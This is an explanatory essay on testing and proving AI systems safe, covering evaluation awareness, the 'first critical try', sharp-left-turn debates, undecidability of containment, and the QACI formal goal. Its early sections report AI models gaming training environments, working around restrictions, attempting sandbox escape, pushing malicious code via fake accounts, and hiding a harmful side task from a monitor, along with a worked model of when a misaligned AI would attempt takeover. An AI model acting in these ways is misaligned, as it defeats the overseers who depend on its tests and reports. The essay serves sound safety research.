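Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to test it on real conversations. Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI that removes the last response from a real conversation and has a new model write a replacement. The model sees very few signs that it is being tested, since everything before its response came from actual use. But the method covers only situations that have already arisen, and a tester can't let the new model act in them, because the user is no longer there.

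Testers have to build an environment for an agent, and it is difficult to do so without leaving clues about where the agent is. AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer for running untrusted software, and took steps to hide its location. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

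Another approach is to leave the signs in place and stop the model from using them. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers suppressed a model's internal representation of being in a test and its safety-related behaviour changed. This is good evidence that the representation affects behaviour in those models. If a tester suppresses the representation and the model behaves equally well, its good behaviour probably doesn't depend on the representation.

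Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, tried to build this into training. While the model learned its task, a small second network predicted from its activations whether it was in a test-like situation, and training penalised the model whenever the prediction was right. He used two open models with three faults that depended on the situation: flattering agreement about science, insecure code after a trigger, and leaks of memorised data. The training reduced all three without making the models less useful.

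The results inside the models were less consistent. Flattery disappeared at about the point where the small network could no longer detect the situation, but insecure code disappeared while the network still could. In some runs a fault went away and came back as Santos-Grueiro increased the penalty. He concludes that the method makes it harder for a model to behave differently in tests but can't guarantee that it won't. A model may still contain the signs of its situation when a small network can't find them.

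### The first critical try

Even if testers removed every sign of testing, they would learn only what the system does with the options it has during the test. Most people have never crashed a helicopter, but only because they have never flown one, so their record doesn't show that they could fly one safely.

Yudkowsky argued in 2022, in *AGI Ruin*, that people will have to get an AI's goals right on the *first critical try*, meaning the first time they run a system that could do irreversible harm if its goals were wrong. Until then, good behaviour may only reflect a lack of opportunity. Take a system with goals nobody intended, which values seizing control at 9, a failed attempt at −1 because people would shut it down, and carrying on as normal at 0. If its chance of success is $p$, trying is worthwhile only when

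$$9p - (1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.1.$$

A version with a 1% chance of success behaves perfectly, and so do its successors with chances of 3% and 8%. The next version has a 12% chance and makes the attempt. Anybody who had plotted bad behaviour against ability for the first three versions would have seen a flat line at zero, the same as for a system with good goals, and would have predicted that the fourth would behave well too.

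Testers can stage an opportunity, for example by giving the system what appears to be a way out of its sandbox. This works only if the system mistakes the staged opportunity for a real one, so testers must first solve the problem of evaluation awareness. They also have to think of the opportunity themselves, and if the system is cognitively uncontainable, they will miss some of its winning options.

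New abilities can make old tests worthless even if no model is waiting for a chance to misbehave. Before using its training environments, Anthropic checks whether a model could earn reward in them by cheating. It had checked some of its computer-use environments with older models that weren't capable enough to find certain loopholes. While training Mythos 5.1, staff noticed that some environments were rewarding destructive actions, such as creating new access keys to get past a login screen. An audit then found that about half of the computer-use environments encouraged cheating or allowed it.

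### A sudden gain in ability

The argument is more worrying if ability can rise a long way between one model and the next, as AISI's results on simulated company networks suggest it can. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks, ending with Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

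Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The conditions were generous because AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions don't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A company that had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to show that its defences could contain OpenAI's models would have been wrong when the next one arrived.

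Pass-or-fail results can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a model must get 20 steps right to complete an attack. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the attack about 1% of the time ($0.8^{20}$). At 99% per step, it completes the attack 82% of the time. Testers who measured single steps would have seen the change coming. AISI tracks something similar, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, but Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* shows that this has been hard to forecast. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February the estimate was 4.7 months, and models released in the spring exceeded that trend too.

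### The case for learning from each model

The range result concerns ability, and a more able system isn't necessarily worse behaved. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that it is easy to confuse the claim that people must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything useful from earlier failures. The first could be true without the second, since engineers can study deception, reward hacking and bad generalisation in systems too weak to do irreversible harm.

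Weak systems with bad goals should also reveal them through failed attempts. The system in the example above calculates its chances perfectly, but real systems make mistakes. If a model with bad goals overestimated its chances once in a million uses, it would make about 1,000 hopeless attempts a day at a billion uses a day. Mythos 5's fake accounts were a clumsy scheme that people noticed and could study. The usual reply is that developers will train such behaviour away, which might only teach the system not to try when it would fail. But nobody has shown that training normally makes a system more cautious without changing its goals.

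Real use also provides evidence that doesn't depend on tests. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and caught it working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. These workarounds were attempts to finish the user's task, and the monitoring found no sign of long-term deception or deliberate underperformance. After the four incidents with misconfigured tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work, and found no others as serious. This is a better record than many people expected of systems this capable. But at a billion responses a day, a rate below 0.01% could still mean tens of thousands of cases daily, and monitoring can miss kinds of misbehaviour it isn't able to detect.

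Current models also seem to lack some of the skills they would need to fool their testers. A model could, for example, misbehave so rarely that a test of ordinary size finds nothing. Anthropic asked models to take a harmless action, such as using a certain variable name, in 1% of cases. A model that could do this would take the action about 40 times in 4,000 attempts, but every model took it zero times unless the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a procedure for making one. Models are better at hiding from a monitor. When Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task unnoticed on a real Linux machine, it succeeded in up to 22% of attempts, the highest rate for any Claude model so far.

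Finally, Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies only to behaviour. If two networks with the same design and the same inputs would act differently outside the tests, their weights must differ, so somebody who understood the weights well enough could tell them apart. Even a partial understanding helps, because each internal check that a model passes rules out some of the systems that behavioural tests could not. It is hard to say how many, and Goldwasser and colleagues' hidden flaws show that someone can deliberately hide a difference from any efficient inspection.

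### The sharp left turn

What people learn from weaker models might not apply to stronger ones. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that at some point a system's abilities will carry over to a very wide range of new situations while its good behaviour will not. He called this the *sharp left turn*. A jump in ability alone would not qualify, so the Astra models' success would be an example only if their goals or conduct had broken down as their abilities grew.

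Soares's reason is that experience corrects mistaken beliefs but not unintended goals. An engineer with a false theory of bridges will see bridges fall down, and the habits of thought that help fix the theory also help with rockets. Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and the brains it produced could also do physics and medicine. People then used those abilities to invent contraception, which lets them have fewer children.

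*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) disputes the example. Pope argues that human abilities took off because people began to use culture to pass on what they had learned. Before that, most of what an animal learned died with it. AI developers already keep what a network learns, in its weights, so they could not produce a similar jump in ability by starting to preserve it. Pope's objection weakens the analogy a good deal but does not refute Soares's more general point about correction. Developers do, however, correct a model's conduct throughout training, which natural selection never did with people's views on contraception.

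Researchers could test the disagreement between Soares and his critics by giving successive models tasks unlike those in their training, setting clear limits on what the models may do, and measuring how well they perform and how often they respect the limits. If Soares is right, at some point respect for the limits should fall sharply while performance keeps rising. If his critics are right, the models should keep respecting the limits as well as performing well. The results would count only if the models had a real chance of gaining something by crossing a limit and were not behaving well because they recognised a test.

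The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, but in Anthropic's audit it was less likely to try to break out of its sandbox. It is unclear how reassuring this improvement is. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

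A sharp left turn in a contained model would show that Soares was right about at least one system, but it is harder to say what would prove him wrong. Every more capable model that keeps to its limits in unfamiliar situations makes his prediction somewhat less likely, but he could always expect the turn to come later. The most convincing evidence against his prediction would be a system that had a real opportunity to do irreversible harm and didn't take it, but getting that evidence would mean running the system and risking the harm.

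## Proving things about a program before it runs

People can prove things about a program without running it, so the program gets no chance to react to signs of a test. That makes proof attractive for a system that nobody can safely try out. But mathematicians showed in the 1930s that no method can answer certain questions about every program. This doesn't mean that nobody could ever prove a highly superhuman system safe, though several writers have concluded that it does.

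### "Solve this puzzle, then open the safe"

A program that adds up a shopping list will stop, but one that keeps adding 1 to a number until the total turns negative will run forever. The *halting problem* is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will stop.

Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose a program $H$ could. A programmer could then use a standard trick to write a program $C$ that reconstructs its own code and runs $H$ on it. $C$ goes into an endless loop if $H$ outputs "stops", and stops if $H$ outputs "runs forever". Either way $H$ is wrong about $C$, so an always-correct $H$ can't exist. A yes-or-no question about programs is *undecidable* if, as here, no single procedure answers it correctly for every program.

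*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) extended this result to harm by taking a program that can't affect the outside world, such as one that works on a puzzle, and adding a harmful instruction at the end. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the example "solve this puzzle, then open the safe". The safe opens only if the puzzle part stops. So anyone with a checker that always correctly predicted whether a program would open the safe could use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

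*Rice's theorem* generalises this to nearly anything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. It covers every property that depends only on what programs do and that some programs have and others lack, such as "harms people" or "accepts exactly one password". It doesn't cover properties of a program's text. For example, it is easy to decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines or contains the instruction to open the safe.

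Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. But their strict definition of containment requires the control to block every program that would harm people and allow every program that wouldn't. Blocking every program that includes the instruction to open the safe would keep the safe shut, but it wouldn't count as containment because it would also block some harmless programs.

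The argument also has to apply to a superintelligence, which would be one particular program, and a question that is undecidable for programs in general may be easy for a particular one. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the system can simulate any program and takes the state of the world as its input, so that questions about this one system are as hard as questions about every program. But a system can simulate a program without carrying out its instructions in the real world. A laptop can run "solve this puzzle, then open the safe" in a window connected only to the screen, and the real safe will stay shut whether or not the puzzle has a solution. The question may therefore be easy for a system whose actions all have to pass a simple check, even though it is undecidable for a system that acts on the result of any computation it receives.

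*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) goes even further, concluding from undecidability that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. The same laptop is a counterexample. It can run any program that fits in its memory, but when it is running a clock, anyone can predict what it will display in an hour.

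Alfonseca and colleagues show how hard such questions get with the example of *busy beavers*, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. For a simple kind of computer with five internal states, the record at the time was 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other programs seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did, so one of them might have beaten the record. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the record was the true maximum. The general problem is undecidable, but people solved it for every machine of that size by finding proofs that fitted those machines.

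### A program as hard as Goldbach's conjecture

Pérez-Acle gives an example of a program that is easy to understand but that nobody can certify. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 20 is the sum of 7 and 13. The program goes through these even numbers in order and opens a safe if it reaches one that isn't. The safe will therefore stay shut forever if and only if the conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to $4 \times 10^{18}$ without finding an exception, so testing the program doesn't help. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps and the safe stayed shut. When he replaced the conjecture with a false one, that every square is below a million, the safe opened at step 1,001.

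A program like this can be unprovable in practice until someone suddenly finds a proof. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, has an equivalent form that a program can test one whole number at a time. Until recently, nobody could have proved that a program which opens the safe on finding an exception would never open it, as with the Goldbach program. Then on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes it as around 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations endorsed the proof of the original hypothesis the next day. The imaginary program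 was never going to open the safe, but there is now a proof of this, and it is far longer than the program.

Pérez-Acle's main results concern *certificates*, finite pieces of evidence that a computer can check. With them, a checker can confirm every violation of a prohibition, but not every case of compliance. Any program that opens the safe has a certificate, the number of the step at which it does so, because a checker can run the program for that many steps and watch. But no certificate scheme can cover every program that never opens the safe. If one did, a computer could run any program of the form "solve this puzzle, then open the safe" while going through all the possible certificates that the safe stays shut. Eventually either the safe would open or a valid certificate would turn up, and the computer would have solved the halting problem, which no computer can do.

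Some rules are even harder to certify, and no certificate scheme can cover either all the compliant programs or all the violators. One such rule is that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. If we run one copy with each secret and only one has published a line so far, the other may be leaking its secret by staying silent, or it may just be slow. Another rule is that every customer must eventually get an answer. There are always more customers to check, and one who has waited a year might still get an answer tomorrow.

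The general condition is that a finite record of what the program has done must settle for good whether it satisfies the rule. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" meets this condition, but rules that say "never" or "always eventually" do not. Pérez-Acle advises people to write rules that meet the condition where they can, but most of what people want from a dangerous system is that it never does certain things.

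Any certificate scheme that never approves an unsafe program also fails to certify some safe program not much longer than the scheme's checker. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the scheme certified the program, the program would open the safe and the certificate would be wrong. The scheme therefore never certifies it, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers by adding fewer than 950 characters to each checker's code. None of the checkers certified its program, and none of the programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps. Anyone who trusts the scheme and follows this argument knows the program is safe. They can add it to the approved list, but the enlarged scheme will fail to certify another program of the same kind.

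### What a time limit buys

If every program must finish within an hour, a checker can find out whether a program opens the safe by running it in isolation for an hour. Pérez-Acle proved that no checker can always get the right answer in a minute by reading the code instead. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before the time limit, the program has time to do the opposite, which makes the prediction wrong. An always-correct checker must therefore spend about the whole hour on at least one program.

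Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that simulated the program for the full limit got the right answer. The other seven, including one that simulated the program for half the limit, were wrong every time about the programs built to defeat them.

Finite memory also makes the question decidable, as a time limit does, so it is decidable for every real computer. A program with $m$ bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in the code, can be in at most $2^m$ different states. If it hasn't opened the safe after $2^m$ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same steps forever. This is little use in practice. With 100 bits, enough to store a dozen letters, the check could take $2^{100}$ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

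These are worst cases, so Pérez-Acle also measured how often random programs are unsafe and how often tests miss the unsafe ones. He generated 2.2 million programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe almost immediately. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9%, and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs and a 128-step test missed none.

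Even with longer tests, up to 0.37% of the compliant programs of a given length still failed the test for the rule about secrets. The two copies of each of these programs published the same endless report at different speeds, so one was always ahead when the test compared them.

Pérez-Acle describes the obstacle as "adversarial rather than typical". Programs that defeat a checker are rare among randomly chosen programs but easy to write deliberately. He acknowledges that random programs are a poor guide to real software. Real programs often do something late on purpose, such as a free trial that locks the user out after 30 days, and a 128-step test would miss that. The adversarial case also matters more when a highly superhuman system writes the program and is trying to get it approved.

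### Systems built to stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system, but argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that developers should build systems that are certain to stop. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so it always stops. If the input has $L$ bits, a computer could in principle run the network on all $2^L$ possible inputs and have a "judge" program decide whether each output is acceptable. Melo and colleagues call this problem "decidable, though intractable". A 100-bit input would require about as many runs as there were steps in the 40-trillion-year check.

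The guarantee can fail when the network runs in a loop. A language model writes one token at a time until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers cut it off after a set number of tokens. An *agent*, which calls the model repeatedly to carry out a task, can run forever even if every call stops. Melo and colleagues want a limit on the whole system, such as a counter that eventually forces the system into a final state it can't leave, which they compare to mortality. Their example of a tractable limit is $2^{80}$ steps, which seems generous, since a system running a billion steps a second would take 38 million years to reach it.

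Being certain to stop isn't quite enough, either. Suppose a program takes an even number greater than 2, looks for two primes that add up to it, and opens the safe if there are none. This program always stops, but proving that it is safe for every input would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture. The inputs must therefore be limited in size as well. Melo and colleagues' networks meet this condition. A fixed limit on the number of steps is also enough, because it limits how much input a program can read.

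In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It concerns statements that are true in every finite structure. For example, "every queue has a last person" is true of any finite queue but not of an endless one. A computer can check such a statement for one finite queue by looking at everyone in it, but Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita treats hardware configurations as the structures and concludes that people can verify a system on one fixed configuration but have no general method for verifying it on all of them.

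Trakhtenbrot's theorem is correct, but it doesn't refute Melo and colleagues. People who run a system want to know how it will behave on their own computers, or perhaps on any computer up to a certain size, and there are only finitely many of those. Even if they wanted a guarantee for every size, the theorem only rules out a method that works for all statements, so the one statement they care about may still have a proof. The statement about queues has a short proof that covers queues of every length.

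Gumbau Mezquita argues that the wider guarantee is necessary because a system that modifies itself might end up in any configuration. But Melo and colleagues propose a system with a built-in limit that it cannot remove.

The stronger part of Gumbau Mezquita's reply is that verifying even one fixed configuration can take an infeasible amount of computation, as examining all of the roughly $10^{44}$ positions in chess would. Melo and colleagues had already conceded this, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. If a system is guaranteed to halt and its inputs are limited, the question is decidable, but nobody could answer it for a large system by trying every case.

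### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita also extends the limit to systems that build successors. He imagines a fixed rule that turns each program into its next version, and asks whether the change preserves safety, meaning that the two versions are either both safe or both unsafe. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, and depends only on the old version's behaviour, Rice's theorem applies, so no procedure can answer the question for every program.

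Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when people know the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule replaces each program with one that gives no answer except possibly for the input 0. The next version is therefore always unsafe, so someone who knows that the current program is safe can predict that its successor won't be. The undecidable question is whether the current program is safe, and his conclusion assumes people already know the answer.

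The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose each program only prints a puzzle, and the rule turns it into a program that solves that puzzle and then opens the safe. Every current version is obviously harmless, but no procedure can determine which successors are harmless. So complete knowledge of how a system behaves now may not be enough to predict how it will behave after it changes itself.

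A system can keep changing its behaviour forever and still have a lasting certificate. For example, suppose a program prints "1" and replaces itself with a program that prints "2", which replaces itself with one that prints "3", and so on. It never stops changing, but it clearly never opens the safe. Gumbau Mezquita's stronger claim, that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate, is therefore false.

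A more useful way to keep a guarantee through changes is for an outside checker to require a proof that each new version obeys the rule before allowing the change. Without a proof, the old version stays in place. If the first version obeys the rule, so does every later one. However, the system must wait for each proof and give up some harmless improvements that it can't prove safe. (A system that has to trust its successor's own proofs faces a further obstacle, Löb's theorem.) Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar arrangement, in which the system halts for verification after each change, but objects that nothing guarantees the verification will succeed. That is true, but as long as the old version keeps running, a failed verification only means going without that improvement.

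He also doubts that a checker can be both simple enough to trust and strong enough to be useful. An overseer weaker than the system would see only part of its behaviour, and one as capable as the system would need its own overseer, and so on. This argument assumes the weaker overseer learns about the system only by watching its outputs on a limited set of inputs. A proof checker instead reads the code and the proof, and a proof can cover every input. The software that checked the 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis could check every step even though it couldn't have found the proof.

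### Choosing a program that has a proof

No method can verify every program, but programmers can choose to run one that they know how to prove things about, and they can design it with the proof in mind.

The limit of 50,000 unsold bottles in Wiener's factory is an example. Let $s_t$ be the counted stock after $t$ decisions and $b_t$ the size of the next batch. Ignoring sales, which only reduce the stock, the program follows the rule

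$$s_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s_t + b_t & \text{if } s_t + b_t \le 50{,}000, \\ s_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the stock is within the limit before a decision, it is within the limit afterwards, whichever line of the rule applies. The factory starts with an empty warehouse, so the count never exceeds 50,000. Pérez-Acle's theorem shows that not every safe program can be certified, which doesn't rule out certifying this one.

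A programmer could also write a controller that behaves identically but has no known proof, for example by adding a line that skips the stock check if Goldbach's conjecture is false. An inspector who had to give a verdict on every possible controller would be stuck, but one who is free to reject this controller can ask the programmer to delete the line.

Pérez-Acle describes this freedom with three sets of programs. Let $O$ be the programs that the checker must admit for the system to be useful, $P$ all the programs that obey the rule, and $A$ the programs the checker actually admits. The requirement is

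$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

The checker must accept everything in $O$ and nothing outside $P$, but it can accept or reject anything else in $P$. So it never has to separate all safe programs from all unsafe ones, which is the undecidable problem.

Before the Linux operating system runs a small program that extends its core, a checker called the eBPF verifier tries to prove that the program is safe. Linux rejects programs that the verifier can't prove safe, even harmless ones, and their authors have to rewrite them. In another approach, called *proof-carrying code*, each program comes with a proof of its own safety, so the checker only has to check the proof instead of finding one.

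Cruder checkers reject more safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible version of some tiny machines. The simplest checker accepted a machine only if the forbidden action appeared nowhere in it. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Methods that ran each program and looked for firmer evidence did much better on very short programs. They certified an answer to the safety question for 98.2% of the 483,641 programs with up to four instructions, and were never wrong.

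Such a checker also has an important advantage over a test if the program's author is highly superhuman, because even an author who knows exactly how the checker works can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. This assumes that the rules of proof are sound and that the checker and its hardware have no flaws to exploit. The program that does the opposite of the checker's prediction works only against checkers that must always answer yes or no. If the checker can refuse programs it can't prove safe, it refuses this one, which then never runs.

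It also assumes that the statement is the right one. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. In Lean's whole-number arithmetic, subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Karazoupis used this to replace the requirement that two primes add up to the even number with a weaker one, which 3 and 3 satisfy for every even number from 6 upwards. Six separate proof checkers accepted the result, although of 999,998 even numbers, 3 and 3 add up to only one, 6. The checkers worked correctly, because the statement they checked was true, but that statement was not Goldbach's conjecture.

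Alfonseca and colleagues knew that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, for instance in train scheduling, but thought this couldn't help with superintelligence, because a superintelligent machine would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. Neither reason seems decisive. A programmer can write the bottle factory's controller in a general-purpose language, and the proof about it holds whatever orders arrive. They are more convincing when they say that the hardest problems, such as epidemics and poverty, do not allow such restrictions. A program that manages an epidemic has to do far more than keep one number below a limit, and nobody knows how to write one by hand.

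### Why trained networks are harder

It is possible to prove things about neural networks. Many networks are built from a simple unit called a *ReLU*, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with two of these units that computes

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 1. If $x$ is below 0, both units output 0, so the network does too. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active and the output is $x$. If $x$ is above 1, the output is $x - (x-1) = 1$. These three cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, so they prove the claim.

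The number of cases to check can double with every unit. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ patterns of active and inactive units, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Many of these never occur and good software can skip others, so people can verify some small networks. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. For a simplified kind of transformer, the design behind modern language models, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory required can grow exponentially. Großmann acknowledges that these results don't show that every network is hard to verify.

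Designed software can have the same worst cases, but programmers avoid them. They usually have a reason for thinking their program is correct, and a proof spells out that reason. If one step of the proof fails, they can see which part of the program to change. Developers of a trained network know that it scored well in training, but that is no reason to expect it to obey a rule on every input. If a proof fails, they can retrain the network, but this changes its billions of numbers, so they have to start the proof again. They may also be trying to prove something false, because a large network that almost always follows a rule probably breaks it on some strange input.

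One way to avoid this problem is to prove something about the software surrounding the network. Melo and colleagues suggest running the judge program on every output and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default. The proof then covers only the judge and its connection to the network, so it holds for any network that finishes running, however large or badly behaved. In the bottle factory, a network could propose when to make each batch, and the stock check would accept or reject each proposal.

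Another way is to have the network write an ordinary program together with a proof, and then run only the program. AI's recent success with long proofs makes this more practical than it was a year ago. It would work for scheduling a factory, which an ordinary program can do, but not for conversation, because nobody has found a way to write an ordinary program that converses well.

Both approaches need a rule that software can check. A judge can easily guarantee that a chatbot never outputs a particular sentence about making a poison, but the chatbot could still give the same instructions in other words. Ruling that out would require a precise definition of a harmful answer, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

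## Writing the goal as mathematics

Software can enforce a rule against harm only if somebody has defined harm. Formal alignment requires defining a good outcome, which is even harder. In the plan of Tamsin Leake, a researcher at the European non-profit Orthogonal, designers first write a goal entirely in mathematics, chosen so that pursuing it leads to good outcomes. They then build an AI that takes the formula as input and pursues it. Writing the goal in mathematics does not by itself prove how the finished system will behave.

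### What a formal goal would make predictable

Orthogonal tests a goal by imagining what an oracle with unlimited computing power, which always finds the highest-scoring action, would do with it. The goal passes if the oracle's actions would be good. Whether it passes is a property of the goal's formula. If the system maximising the formula is capable enough, it doesn't matter whether it is a neural network or a machine nobody has invented yet. An overseer who knew that a goal passed, and that a capable enough system was pursuing it, could predict a good outcome without predicting any of the system's actions.

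But the prediction could be vague. As Bostrom noted, people can know what an agent values and still have no idea what the result would physically look like.

Orthogonal wants the goal written as mathematics because an AI would have to interpret words using its own concepts, which change as it learns. If people who count whales as fish pass a law to protect fish, it becomes unclear whether the law covers whales once biologists decide that whales are mammals. An AI that keeps revising its understanding of the world might reinterpret "person" or "harm" in the same way, and there may be nobody able to correct its goal.

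The symbols in a formula keep their meaning, but a goal about the real world still has to refer to things in that world. Designers therefore need exact mathematical definitions of those things that stay accurate however hard a system optimises for them. Orthogonal calls these definitions "true names". Nobody has one for happiness, so most of the proposals try to use things that are easier to define.

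### Eventual and continuous alignment

The machine that managed the river improved the valley at first and ruined it later. Leake wants the opposite, a goal that is aligned "starting from a certain point" and not merely "up to a certain point". A goal is *eventually aligned* if pursuing it leads to good outcomes once the system is capable enough, and *continuously aligned* if the outcomes are also good at every lower level of capability.

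For example, a first-year medical student who wants to save a patient may kill them by operating, while an experienced surgeon with the same goal saves them. The goal "save this patient" is eventually aligned, but the student still should not operate.

Eventual alignment would protect people from a sharp left turn, because gains in ability would make the outcome better. But the system would be dangerous until it became capable enough. Orthogonal proposes making sure that the system has passed this point before launch. Leake also suggests controlling the order in which the system gains its abilities, so that it might, for example, learn to predict people before it can do much to them. Neither proposal includes a way to find out how capable the system must be.

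It also makes testing much less useful. If a weak system does harm, it may have the wrong goal or may be bad at pursuing the right one, and if it does well, its goal may still fail later, like the river machine's. A system launched past the dangerous point is already powerful on its first run, so nearly all the confidence has to come from studying the formula.

### How QACI works

The most detailed formal goal is the *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, which Orthogonal pronounces "quashy". It leaves the definition of a good outcome to a person, and defines only what that person would have answered if asked. The formula refers to computer files rather than the person, because a string of 0s and 1s is far easier to describe in mathematics than a human being.

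Suppose that a researcher finds a question file on her computer on Monday morning and has until Friday to save an answer file. The real question file contains random bits, and it doesn't matter what she does with it. What matters is what she would have saved if the file had contained a proper question. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, define this in a long series of formulas, which come to roughly six steps:

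1. Take every universe that a computer could generate, giving more weight to those with simpler starting conditions. One of them should be ours.
2. Search each universe's history for the question file and for two very large "observation" files, one from before the question and one from after it. The observation files help to identify the right place and time. They would hold things like the AI's own code and a copy of Wikipedia.
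3. Wherever the files turn up, swap the question file for another of exactly the same length. The new one contains a request such as "return a good scoring of actions", followed by zeros to fill the space.
4. Run the altered universe forward and look for the answer file.
5. Read each answer as a piece of mathematics that gives every possible action a score from 0 to 1, and throw out answers that don't work as mathematics.
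6. Average the scores, using the weights.

Nobody would carry out these steps, but they still define a score for each action, just as "the number of grains of sand on Earth" defines a number nobody has counted. The AI's task is to guess which action has the highest score.

In simplified form, the score of an action $a$ is

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_h w(h) \sum_r P_h(r \mid q')\; u_r(a).$$

Each $h$ is a hypothesis about which universe is ours and where the question file is in it, and $w(h)$ is its weight. Under hypothesis $h$, $P_h(r \mid q')$ is the fraction of answers that are $r$ when question $q'$ replaces the real one. The score that answer $r$ assigns to action $a$ is $u_r(a)$.

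Steps 2 and 3 need the most work, because the laws of physics don't mention files. Leake and Persson use pairs of programs. The first program, $f$, takes a complete state of the world, $\omega$, and splits it into the file and everything else. The second, $g$, puts the two back together. If $\tau$ stands for everything else, then

$$f(\omega) = (q, \tau) \quad \text{and} \quad \omega' = g(q', \tau),$$

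where $\omega'$ is the altered world, in which only the question differs. Many absurd pairs of programs would also satisfy these equations. Short, fast programs therefore get more weight, and so do pairs whose altered worlds share more of their past with the real one. In one version of the weighting, each extra bit of program length divides the weight by four.

The answer file must also carry a signature, which a computer calculates from the answer and the question. One reason seems to be that a program $f$ could otherwise "find" an answer that it had made up, though a LessWrong reader could not see any purpose for the signature. It is supposed to require so much computation that neither these programs nor the AI can forge it, while the researcher's equipment can still produce it. Leake and Persson suggest a calculation that needs a quantum computer, with the AI confined to ordinary ones.

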